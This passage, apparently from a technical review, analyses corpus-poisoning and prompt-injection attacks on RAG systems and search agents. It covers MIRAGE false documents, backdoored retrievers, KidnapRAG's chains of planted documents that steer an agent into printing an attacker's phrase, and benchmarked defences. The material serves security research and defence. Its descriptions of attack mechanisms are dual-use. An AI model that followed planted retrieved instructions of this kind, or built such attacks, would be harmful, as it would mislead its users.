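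Chen and colleagues tested the attack on biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials on each. The target system retrieved the top five documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and passed them to GPT-4o mini. The attacker targeted either one fact or all the facts in a document. The attacker had not seen the test questions, which came from the original datasets.

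The paper's attack success rates appear to count only trials in which the retriever returned the planted document, because the success rate on BioASQ is higher than the retrieval rate, and the paper leaves the success rate undefined for attacks that were never retrieved. The last column is the product of the two rates, which gives the share of all trials that succeeded.

| Target | Dataset | Retrieved | Model gave the false claim, if retrieved | Both |
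|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| One fact | FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| One fact | TiEBe | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Whole document | BioASQ | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| Whole document | FinQA | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Whole document | TiEBe | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

MIRAGE usually succeeded when it targeted one fact, but it succeeded in fewer than one trial in five when the document had to cover every fact. This is consistent with the limit on universal passages, since a document has only one vector and the vectors of the possible questions about it point in different directions. On FinQA, MIRAGE was hardly better than an adapted version of PoisonedRAG, which succeeded in about 16.8% of trials.

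The attacker has to anticipate what the user will ask about, but not the exact wording. In the tests with one fact, the user always asked about the fact the attacker had changed. An attacker targeting the Namibian question could guess that some sub-query would be about Sam Nujoma's successor, and write a false document on that subject. Chen and colleagues did not test multi-hop questions or agents.

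The MIRAGE paper also tested an injected instruction for comparison, using the same imagined questions. With one fact as the target, the retriever returned the instruction in 59.6% of trials on BioASQ, 99.8% on FinQA and 98.6% on TiEBe. When it was retrieved, GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer 38.9%, 80.2% and 27.0% of the time, respectively. The instruction was retrieved almost as often as MIRAGE's text on two of the datasets, but the model accepted false prose more often than it obeyed the instruction.

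MIRAGE documents also transferred well between retrievers. In one test, documents made with a commercial OpenAI model reached the top five results for 75.1% of questions when a different, open model did the retrieval. Universal passages made of token strings almost never transferred, possibly because they exploit the parameters of a particular retriever, while any good retriever processes ordinary sentences about a subject in much the same way.

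Retrieving more documents did not help the defender in this experiment. When $k$ rose from 5 to 20 on BioASQ, with one fact as the target, the share of trials in which the retriever returned the planted document rose from 75.7% to 95.1%. Among those trials, the attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 62.8%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the success rate across all trials stayed between 58% and 60%.

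### Training the retriever to return a planted command

An attacker can plant a universal passage, whose embedding is close to those of many queries. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead altered the retriever so that it embeds queries closer to the planted text.

Many developers fine-tune a retriever, meaning they train an existing model further on examples from their own field. In this attack, the developer uses a fine-tuning dataset supplied by the attacker. Most of its examples pair a query with a relevant document, but some pair queries about a chosen subject with a single planted document that contains an injected instruction. Training changes only the query encoder. Afterwards, queries about the chosen subject have vectors close to the planted document's vector, whatever their exact wording. This is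 a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only for certain inputs.

Clop and Teglia used two subjects, with a planted document for each. The document for questions about Alzheimer's disease contained a command to include a link, and the one for questions about nutrition contained a command to advertise a food delivery service. They compared the backdoor with planting alone, in which the attacker left the retriever unchanged and added a small set of documents about the subject, written by ChatGPT and also containing commands. The table shows results on HotpotQA with five retrieved documents.

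| Subject | Attack | Retrieval rate | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Mistral 7B | ASR, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Planting alone | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Backdoor | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Nutrition | Planting alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Nutrition | Backdoor | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When the attacker only plants documents, the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3 and Mistral equals the retrieval rate. These models seem to have followed nearly every injected instruction they received, so attacks failed almost only when the planted document was not retrieved. The retriever backdoor removed this obstacle and made the greatest difference for nutrition, a broad subject that ordinary planted documents covered poorly.

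The models often obeyed the commands, partly because the commands suited the questions. Clop and Teglia also tested the same models with commands placed directly among the retrieved documents and not matched to the subject, and Vicuna's ASR never exceeded 0.27. The researchers suggest that a model follows an instruction more readily when it fits the information the model is processing. For example, a link presented as a source on Alzheimer's disease looks less out of place in an answer about that disease.

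With Vicuna, adding genuine documents weakened the backdoor attack on the Alzheimer's questions from HotpotQA but had little effect on nutrition questions. On the Alzheimer's questions, the attack success rate fell from 0.83 with three retrieved documents to 0.46 with 20, although the retriever returned the planted document almost every time.

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the backdoor's document used a more insistent command than the other attack's documents. The system also searched only once per question, even on HotpotQA. But the developer would have had little reason to suspect the retriever, because its precision on other HotpotQA queries was the same as after fine-tuning on clean data.

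### Tampering that lasts through a whole search

In *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), Xu, Hua and Xiao studied a tampered retriever inside an agent that searches repeatedly. The victim downloads the retriever from a malicious provider and uses it with an honest agent and a corpus the attacker has not altered.

A backdoor that affects only one search may achieve little here. If the retriever hides the passage on Nujoma from the first search, the agent can rephrase its query and find the passage in the second. To keep the evidence hidden, the tampering has to work in every search. A retriever that hides the passage in 90% of searches would hide it in all of three independent searches only 73% of the time. An injected instruction that ends the run, by contrast, needs to be retrieved and take effect only once.

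The attack depends on a particular design, in which the retriever receives the user's original question $Q$ joined to the agent's latest sub-query $q_t$:

$$x_t = Q \oplus q_t$$

The backdoor responds to an activation word in the original question, such as "author". Because $Q$ is part of every search, the word stays in the input even when the agent changes its sub-query. To make the retriever return a chosen document $d^*$ each time, the attacker adds up the training loss over all $T$ searches. In simplified form:

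$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_t,d^*)}}{\sum_{d} e^{\text{sim}(x_t,d)}}$$

This is the ordinary training loss for dense retrieval, with the attacker's document in place of a passage that answers the question. The attacker also trains on normal examples so that the retriever works properly when the activation word is absent.

Xu and colleagues pursued three objectives: hiding useful evidence, keeping one chosen document in the results, and making the agent search for longer. The table compares the same tampered retriever without and with the activation word on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. F1 measures agreement with the correct answer. The first two rows show results for the retriever E5, and the last shows results for the strongest version of the attack.

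| Objective | Answer F1 | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hide useful evidence | 54.0 to 25.6 | Less relevant passages replace the evidence |
| Keep one document in the results | 57.0 to 28.1 | Document in the top three in every search, for all questions |
| Prolong the search | Down 28.9 points | 78.5% more searches, 81.1% more text in the model's input |

For the second objective, the chosen document was a genuine article on Pavia Cathedral, irrelevant to nearly all the questions. The agent responded with more searches, averaging 3.00 instead of 2.22, but its accuracy did not recover. Later searches can correct an error only if the retriever returns documents relevant to them.

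The third objective is to delay the agent's decision to stop searching. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on past searches to estimate which passages tend to come just before an agent stops, then trained the retriever to favour other passages. On the TriviaQA question set, this more than doubled the time the agent took to answer.

An ordinary user can trigger the backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions that already contained "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever. An agent that searches with the sub-query alone might be safer, because later sub-queries might not contain the activation word. Xu and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the attack would still work against such an agent.

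None of the three attacks uses an injected instruction. If the attacker could also plant a document, a retriever of this kind could give the agent the same command at every step. These results do not show whether the agent would eventually obey it.

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker plants five passages in the corpus and adds text to every user question. This text steers the search to those passages and includes a command to answer a different question. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.97 to 1.00 across eight language models, but the command reached the model through the query rather than through a retrieved passage.

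### How realistic the required access is

These experiments assume very different kinds of access, and few of them measured whether a model obeys a retrieved command.

| Study | What the attacker must control or know | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Text in the corpus and the retriever's parameters, usually also sample queries | Retrieval only |
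| Chen and colleagues | One document in the corpus | Retrieval and false answers, with a command for comparison |
| Clop and Teglia | A document in the corpus, plus fine-tuning data for the backdoor | Retrieval and obedience to a retrieved command |
| Xu and colleagues | The retriever that the victim installs | Retrieval, answer quality and length of search |
| Wang and colleagues | Text in the corpus and every user's query | Retrieval and false answers, with the command in the query |

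MIRAGE requires the least access, because the attacker needs no contact with the system. Anyone can publish a document on a website or forum that a system might collect. A company that indexes only its own reviewed documents would be much harder to attack this way.

Universal passages are a realistic attack if the system uses a known open retriever, because its parameters are public. An attacker targeting a commercial embedding service would not have its parameters, and passages made with another model would probably fail. Even with the right model, the attacker may need to plant hundreds of obviously nonsensical passages.

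The backdoor tested by Clop and Teglia works only if the victim makes two mistakes, fine-tuning the retriever on the attacker's data and adding the attacker's document to the corpus. Some developers might accept both from the same supplier in a ready-made dataset for a specialised field, but attackers would have fewer opportunities to do this than to publish a web page.

A developer can install a tampered retriever through a single mistake. Xu and colleagues point out that developers often reuse public models because training their own is expensive. The attack can work even when the corpus is carefully reviewed, because every document in it stays genuine. The attack is much less likely if the developer downloads the original model from its known publisher and checks that the file is unchanged.

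Wang and colleagues suggest that a compromised plugin, or a server that passes on requests, could change users' queries. This is possible, but an attacker in that position may be able to read private questions or alter the answers directly, without planting any text. The near-perfect ASR is therefore a poor measure of the danger from someone who can only add text to the corpus.

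## A chain of planted documents: KidnapRAG

KidnapRAG, an attack that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, gets the agent to run searches that the attacker chose in advance, whereas universal passages and altered retrievers are ways of matching searches the attacker has not seen. Only the first planted document has to match a query the agent wrote by itself. After that, each planted document supplies the next query.

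### Three kinds of document

The documents in the chain have three roles:

- A Bait document matches one of the agent's own sub-queries and recommends a different search.
- A Chain-Link document appears in the results of a recommended search. It gives the agent a reason to continue and recommends another search. A chain has up to four of these.
- The Mal-Ins document, short for "malicious instruction", appears in the results of the last search and tells the agent what to print as its answer.

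A language model writes five Bait documents for each sub-query the attacker has observed. These documents mention facts the agent is likely to be looking for, but present them as errors and claim that the recommended search will serve the agent's original purpose. Choi and colleagues wrote five versions of each remaining document by hand and reused them for every question, so a chain with four links has 25 reusable documents.

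In the orchid example, the agent first searches for *Broughtonia*. In the Bait document, it reads a claim that this is not a valid genus and an instruction to look for a quotation by a person who does not exist. The agent writes that it needs to follow the instructions and searches for the quotation, whereas after reading a single planted command it had returned to the question and searched for *Laeliocattleya*. Four more searches follow, each recommended in the previous document. The last of these, the sixth overall, returns the command to print the harmful phrase, and the agent obeys without having looked up the second orchid.

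The chain contains instructions from the start, although the paper describes the attack as a gradual redirection of the agent's reasoning. The attack replaces one command that agents often ignored with a series of smaller ones that they followed more often. This may work because searching, unlike printing an unrelated phrase, is already part of the agent's task.

### Why the later documents need no trigger text

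A dense retriever returns $k$ passages even if none of them is about the query. When the query names an invented person, the best genuine passages are only loosely related to it, so the competition level is low.

Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.70 to the query meant to retrieve it. If the five best genuine passages score between 0.75 and 0.86, as in the earlier example, the planted passage misses the top five. But if the query is about an invented person and no genuine passage scores above 0.45, the five versions of the planted document fill all five places.

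The attacker also writes the query before the agent does, and can copy it into the later document that it should retrieve, so there is no need to guess the query or search for better trigger text. The first step is difficult because the Bait document still has to outrank genuine passages about the user's subject, and the agent then has to accept the detour.

### How often the chain succeeded

For each setting, the table compares the chain's attack success rate (ASR) with that of the most successful other attack Choi and colleagues ran. The target is the harmful phrase.

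| Model and framework | HotpotQA, chain / best other | MuSiQue, chain / best other | 2WikiMultihopQA, chain / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReAct | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ReAct | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.18 |
| QwQ-32B, WebThinker | 0.51 / 0.04 | 0.57 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WebThinker | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.07 | 0.39 / 0.10 |

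The chain made the largest difference with Llama and the two reasoning models. With the reasoning models, WebThinker's summaries may be more likely to keep a recommended search than a bare command, because the recommendation looks like useful information about what to do next. This is a guess, since the paper does not compare the summaries.

With Qwen2.5-32B, the chain had no clear advantage over Fake Completion, the best other attack. On HotpotQA the chain led by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 17, and the intervals for the other two datasets also included zero. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that three of the 12 comparisons are not statistically significant, but leaving Fake Completion out of their main table makes the chain's lead with Qwen look larger. Their three repeated runs do not resolve this uncertainty, because the ReAct agents ran at temperature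 zero, where a model chooses its most likely next token, and Qwen's results hardly varied between runs.

The ASR was highest on MuSiQue for every model, possibly because these questions take more searches, each of which could retrieve a Bait document. The agents also answered only 17% to 38% of MuSiQue questions correctly without an attack, so they often had no good answer to give instead. The chain reduced Llama's accuracy on this dataset from 38% to 1%.

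When the target was the database command instead of the harmful phrase, the chain's average ASR across the 12 settings fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but the chain still had the highest ASR in 11 of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, where the Combined attack reached 0.42 and the chain 0.39. That gap is three questions out of 100 and could easily be chance. On MuSiQue, with the same model and target, the chain reached 0.66 and the next-best attack 0.45.

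### Removing or merging documents

To find out what each role contributes, Choi and colleagues removed one kind of document at a time. They also merged the three roles into a single document that kept the content but needed no further searches. These are the ASRs on HotpotQA:

| Planted documents | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
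| No Bait documents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| No Chain-Link documents | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| No Mal-Ins document | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All roles merged into one document | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The comparison with the merged document is the most important because it separates the effect of the documents' content from the effect of the searches between them. Merging the documents lowered the ASR in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.39 to 0.12 with Qwen on HotpotQA. This supports the claim that the sequence matters.

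However, the final command may exaggerate the effect because it requires the earlier steps to appear in the agent's search history. An agent that reads everything in one merged document has not run those searches, and the paper does not mention changing the requirement for this version. Testing both versions without the requirement would show more clearly how much the sequence contributes.

Without the Mal-Ins document, the ASR is zero because no other document contains the attacker's phrase, but the detour alone still reduces accuracy. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 75% without an attack to 18%, and Qwen's fell from 68% to 24%. The WebThinker agents recovered better, with accuracy falling from 71% to 61% for QwQ and from 68% to 60% for DeepSeek.

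Without Bait documents, the attack still succeeded on 21% of HotpotQA questions with Qwen and 45% of MuSiQue questions with Llama. This is puzzling because the user's question doesn't mention the invented person, so the agent should have no reason to search for the rest of the chain.

Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 0.68 to 0.40, so the planted documents must have reached the agent regularly. The retriever seems unlikely to have returned the later documents by accident that often from among 5.2 million passages. If Choi and colleagues put the observed sub-queries at the start of the remaining documents, as they did for the other attacks, the agent could have entered the chain at a later point. The test would then measure how much the Bait document's message helps, not what happens when the chain has no entry point. The paper does not report which documents the agent retrieved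 first.

### How long the chain should be

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of Chain-Link documents from zero to four. The first four columns of results are ASRs on HotpotQA, and the last is an average calculated from the paper's figures for all four models and three datasets.

| Chain-Link documents | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Average, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
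| 0 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Every ASR in the paper's main results equals the highest of the five values for that model and dataset. The main table therefore appears to report the best chain length for each setting, chosen on the same 100 questions used to measure success. An attacker who always used three links would get an average ASR of 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the selected lengths, so the selection inflates the results only a little.

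It is not obvious that a longer chain should work better, because the agent has more opportunities to leave it. Let $b$ be the probability that the agent follows the Bait document, $c$ the probability that it follows each of $n$ links, and $m_n$ the probability that it obeys the final command after a chain of that length. Then

$$\text{ASR}_n = b\,c^n\,m_n$$

With $c=0.95$, for example, four links would keep only 81% of the agents that followed the Bait document. If a longer chain has a higher ASR, the agents that reach the end must be more likely to obey. For QwQ on HotpotQA, the ASR rose from 0.19 with no links to 0.51 with three. If the Bait document worked equally well in both cases, $m_n$ must have risen by a factor of at least 2.7. The ASR fell to 0.31 with a fourth link, possibly because more agents left the chain, but the paper does not report how many reached each document.

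The average hardly changed between zero links and one, then rose sharply with two. This may be because of the first Chain-Link document, which explains why the invented quotation is supposedly needed to deal with the user's request. The chain with one link leaves this document out and uses the second, so going from one link to two adds the explanation as well as another search. The condition in the final command, which refers to four earlier steps, could also favour longer chains, but it cannot be decisive because chains with two or three links often did as well as chains with four.

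### What the reasoning-path measures add

An ASR shows only how a run ended. Choi and colleagues used three further measures to examine how the agent got there.

Reasoning Path Divergence compares the embeddings of the agent's reasoning steps with those from a run without an attack. It measures differences in both the content of the steps and how the reasoning moves from one step to the next. A high score alone shows that the agent took a different reasoning path, which could be a dead end.

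The Target Redirection Score measures whether the reasoning moved towards the attacker's answer. Let $z_1$ and $z_m$ be the embeddings of the first and last reasoning steps, $y_t$ the embedding of the attacker's target answer and $y_c$ that of the correct answer:

$$S = \big[\cos(z_m,y_t)-\cos(z_1,y_t)\big] - \big[\cos(z_m,y_c)-\cos(z_1,y_c)\big]$$

Suppose the similarity to the attacker's answer rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the similarity to the correct answer falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The score is then $0.4-(-0.1)=0.5$.

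Across 1,200 questions, the average redirection score was 0.31 for successful attacks and −0.01 for failed ones. The score's correlation with success was 0.64, compared with 0.28 for divergence. The correlation is stronger partly because the last reasoning step in a successful attack often repeats the phrase the agent is about to print, as in the orchid example, so the step's embedding is close to the attacker's answer. The score therefore describes successful attacks well but provides little independent evidence of why they succeeded.

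The Answer Preference Score is more useful because it tracks the model through the run. After each step, Choi and colleagues calculated how strongly the model favoured finishing with the correct answer and how strongly it favoured doing what the attacker wanted next. On HotpotQA, once the agent had retrieved a Bait document, its preference for the correct answer fell or failed to recover, while its preference for the attacker's action stayed high. Until the last step, that action was another search, so the score supports the claim that the agent stays in the chain but does not show that it gradually comes to accept the harmful phrase as an answer.

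### When the attacker cannot see the sub-queries

Some research products display their search queries and part of their reasoning, which Choi and colleagues argue an attacker can use to write Bait documents. Because other products hide this information, the researchers retested the two WebThinker agents without letting the attacker see the reasoning or the sub-queries.

| Model | HotpotQA, visible / hidden | MuSiQue, visible / hidden | 2WikiMultihopQA, visible / hidden |
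|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.24 |

Hiding the sub-queries reduced the average ASR by about a third, from 0.45 to 0.31. A chain can withstand this loss of information better than an attack that must match several searches, because the agent has to retrieve a suitable Bait document only once and the rest of the chain does not depend on the user's question.

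The paper does not say how the attacker wrote the Bait documents in this test. The attacker may have matched them to the user's full question or to guessed sub-queries, which would test different abilities. Either way, the attacker still knew which question the user would ask. Choi and colleagues did not run this test with ReAct, where the temperature setting probably made the first sub-query under attack the same as the one the attacker had observed. An agent whose queries vary more from run to run would be harder to prepare for.

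### Reaching an agent on the open web

Choi and colleagues assume in their experiments that the search system has indexed the planted documents. They point out that on the open web, indexing may take time, search providers may filter sources or favour established domains, and platforms may remove harmful pages. They also tested only two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, and no systems with separate planners, verifiers or several cooperating agents.

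An invented name should help the attacker on the web too, because few other pages would contain it. The Bait document faces much more competition. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) gives an idea of how often a new page can overcome it. The study put harmless help pages for 56 tasks on public domains and let a coding agent search with Bing. The agent retrieved the intended page in 46 tasks (82%) and used its guidance in 43. In the ten tasks where it did not retrieve the page, genuine pages with similar titles ranked higher. The pages covered specific technical tasks, so the retrieval rate may not apply to questions about well-known people or places. They also did not contain KidnapRAG's conspicuous commands.

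### Other attacks that use several documents

Several other teams have designed attacks that guide an agent from one document to another. Their methods show which parts of KidnapRAG an attacker might not need, but they do not replicate its results.

*EcoGEO* (2026), published two months before KidnapRAG, uses an entry page that leads a search agent to supporting pages about a product. The agent follows links, so the attacker does not have to dictate a search. The supporting pages describe the product consistently, in the style of different kinds of source.

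*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spreads an argument over up to five documents, each building on the conclusions of the earlier ones. It targets an agent that divides a broad question into subtasks and writes a report. If the agent reads planted text while planning, it may create a subtask that retrieves more planted text. With five documents, planted claims made up 26.4% of the content of reports on 25 questions, measured by a score that gives more weight to claims the researchers consider more influential. This score is not an ASR, so it cannot be compared with KidnapRAG's figures.

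In that experiment, a web search returned genuine documents for each subtask, and Pan and colleagues added the planted ones before ranking the combined set. The planted documents therefore had to outrank genuine results, but the web search did not have to find them. More rounds of research did not steadily increase the damage. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% as the number of rounds rose from one to four.

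*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes KidnapRAG in a survey and tests an attack that also relies on an invented term. The first planted page is a buying guide that mentions a made-up measure of product quality. It contains no instruction and does not name the product the attacker wants to promote. The attacker hopes the agent will decide on its own to look up the measure. Two other planted pages explain the measure and show the promoted product scoring highest on it.

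Luo and colleagues tested this on 20 categories of invented products with three newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. In 72% of runs, the agent searched for the made-up measure, and in 16% it recommended the attacker's product first. With fewer genuine pages about the products, these figures rose to 88% and 28%, and the attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen but only 7.5% with DeepSeek. Three pages that praised the product directly and included a command to recommend it succeeded in only 5% and 1% of runs.

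The chain mattered less here than in KidnapRAG. In tests with Qwen and DeepSeek, removing the buying guide lowered the success rate from 12.5% to 10.0% with the full set of genuine pages and from 27.5% to 18.8% with the smaller set, but neither difference was statistically significant. The other planted pages were about the same products as the user's question, so the agent often found them in its first round of searches. The experiment shows that newer models will search for an invented term without being told to. Because the search engine used keywords and the main collection had only 360 genuine pages, the results don't show how often a dense retriever would return the planted pages from a large corpus.

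## Defences tested, and the difficulty that multi-hop questions add

An operator can defend against planted text before the search, among the results, while the model reads, or when the model tries to act on what it has read. RAG Security Bench (Zhang et al., May 2025) tested seven defences against planted false statements and instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy when the planted text is a copy of the question followed by an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. As before, GPT-4o-mini answers after a single search that returns five passages.

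| Defence | What it does | Natural Questions, ASR / accuracy | HotpotQA, ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – | – / 0.82 | – / 0.92 |
| None | – | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 0.93 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that looks unnatural | 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually long vectors | 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
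| InstructRAG | Has the model justify its use of the passages | 0.41 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.34 |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model remembers | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| RobustRAG | Reads each passage separately | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.32 |
| TrustRAG | Filters clusters of passages, then also consults the model's memory | 0.03 / 0.72 | 0.08 / 0.58 |

Only four defences worked at all, and they were less effective on HotpotQA. Accuracy with these defences was also lower on HotpotQA, although the undefended system had done better there when nobody attacked it.

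On HotpotQA, the planted passages filled all five retrieval slots, so practically every correct answer under attack came from what GPT-4o-mini had learned in training. The same defences would probably do worse on a company's internal documents, which the model was not trained on. An attacker who knows which defence a system uses can revise the planted text to get past it, so tests with existing attacks probably overstate the protection.

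### Rewording the query, or fetching more passages

Paraphrasing is meant to break the match between the query and a copied question, but it hardly does so because a dense retriever gives similar vectors to two wordings of the same question. HijackRAG reports a similar result on HotpotQA, where rewording lowered the attack success rate only from 0.97 (the figure for Llama 3 8B) to 0.90.

Paraphrasing did more against AgentPoison, which relies on an optimised string of words in the user's question. Its ASR fell from 0.99 to 0.48 on Natural Questions and from 1.00 to 0.25 on HotpotQA, presumably because the paraphrase dropped the string. But paraphrasing may also damage a question. In the test of another attack, Phantom, it reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 0.99 to 0.69, even though the undefended retriever had returned almost none of the planted texts.

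Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted text, but this helps only if the extra passages contain the answer. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective however many passages the system retrieved, because the corpus held few correct passages for each question. After they added correct passages to the corpora, retrieving more passages brought in more planted texts but did not make the attacks more successful.

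Chang and colleagues tested several defences against the triggers they had found by search, and concluded that the defences could not adequately prevent the retrieval of planted text. An operator therefore also needs protection after retrieval.

### Filtering what the search returns

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it is

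$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity filter removes texts whose perplexity under a language model is above a chosen threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is 0.01, the perplexity is 100. A copied question followed by a plain command is ordinary English, so its perplexity is not unusually high and the filter does not remove it.

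Optimised strings are easier to catch, but not reliably. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered AgentPoison's ASR from 1.00 to 0.57, but on Natural Questions it had no effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that no single threshold separates planted from genuine text in a corpus drawn from many sources.

The norm filter removes passages with long embedding vectors. Vector length gives planted passages no advantage under the benchmark's cosine similarity, so the filter removed few passages.

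TrustRAG looks for resemblance between passages. It groups the retrieved passages with K-means, which sorts vectors around central points, and discards those it flags as suspicious. The model then answers from its own knowledge and any passages that remain. Zhang and colleagues report from TrustRAG's logs that it often discarded every passage, even when all of them were genuine.

Phantom's planted texts stayed out of the results, so its test gives a rough idea of how much losing the passages lowers accuracy. The undefended system correctly answered 99% of the Natural Questions and 97% of the HotpotQA questions. With TrustRAG, it answered 82% and 59%. The drop was more than twice as large on HotpotQA, perhaps because a model that has to answer a two-hop question from memory must know both facts.

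Even a filter that discards only some passages is riskier when a question takes several hops. Suppose it wrongly discards each genuine passage with probability $d$, independently of the others, and the question needs $m$ particular passages. The chance that all of them survive is

$$P = (1-d)^m$$

If a defence has a 20% chance of discarding each needed passage ($d=0.20$), independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all of them is 80% for one passage, 64% for two and 41% for four. Several passages can often answer a simple question, so losing one may not matter, but a multi-hop question may depend on a single passage for the name that links two facts.

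RAGDefender also relies on similarities between the retrieved passages. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama 8B. They put false statements, written by PoisonedRAG's method, directly among the retrieved passages, so the test did not measure whether a search would find them. With two planted passages out of five, RAGDefender cut the ASR from 0.77 to 0.32. With one out of five, it did not lower the ASR, which went from 0.68 to 0.70.

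A lone planted passage has no near-copy that would expose it, which would explain the failure. However, RAGDefender lowered the ASR from 0.66 to 0.25 when only one of ten retrieved passages was planted. It evidently does not always need a second planted passage, and the number of retrieved passages also matters.

### Reading each passage separately

When a model reads all the passages together, a command in one passage can affect how it treats the others. RobustRAG has the model answer the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage. It then ranks the keywords in these separate answers and uses the ranking to produce a final answer. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, so it should not determine the final answer if most passages are genuine.

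That protection assumes that one genuine passage is enough to answer the question. In the invented example below, a system has retrieved one planted passage and three genuine ones, and the model answers from those four passages alone.

| Passage | "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" | "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, names a false successor for both questions | False name | False name |
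| Names Nujoma as the first president | No answer | No answer |
| Says that Pohamba followed Nujoma | Pohamba | No answer |
| Another page that says the same | Pohamba | No answer |

The correct answer wins by two to one on the simple question. No genuine passage connects the two facts in the multi-hop question, so the planted passage supplies the only answer. A single planted passage can therefore have more influence when the model reads the passages separately than when it reads them together.

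RAG Security Bench does not show this effect clearly. In the Phantom test, where the retrieved results contained almost no planted text, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by similar amounts on Natural Questions (from 0.99 to 0.84) and HotpotQA (from 0.97 to 0.85). GPT-4o-mini could have filled in missing facts from memory, and many HotpotQA questions need only one passage. A fairer test would use MuSiQue questions on subjects the model does not know.

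Voting also does not easily explain the attack results. On HotpotQA, all five passages contained the injected instruction, so there were no genuine passages to outvote them, yet the ASR fell from 0.99 to 0.40. Some other part of RobustRAG must have weakened the instruction. RobustRAG was much less effective against instructions to refuse, with an ASR of 0.75 on HotpotQA.

An agent could avoid the problem by reading passages separately after each sub-query, since a sub-query such as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is a simple question. Four searches that return five passages each would require 20 readings. The agent would also have to get all four hops right, which would happen only 66% of the time if it were 90% accurate at each.

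### Keeping the passages apart inside the model

Dekel and colleagues tried a compromise between reading passages jointly and reading them separately, called Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG). In an ordinary language model, each token's representation draws on all the tokens before it through attention, so a false statement can affect how the model represents a genuine passage later in the prompt. SDAG blocks attention between passages.

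Let $A_{r,c}=1$ mean that the token at position $r$ may draw on the token at position $c$. $B_T$ stands for the task instructions, and $B_C$ for the question and any other context that is not a retrieved passage.

$$A_{r,c}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } (c\in B_T,\ \text{or } r\in B_C,\ \text{or } r \text{ and } c \text{ are in the same passage})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

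SDAG separates the passages from one another but doesn't require any single passage to answer the question, because the model can still combine them when it processes the question or writes the answer. On the Namibian question, the model processes the passage about Pohamba without using the passage that calls Nujoma the first president, but it can still join the two facts at either of those steps.

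Dekel and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and one planted false statement among the retrieved passages. These are the results for Llama 8B:

| Dataset | Passages | Ordinary attention, ASR / accuracy | SDAG, ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
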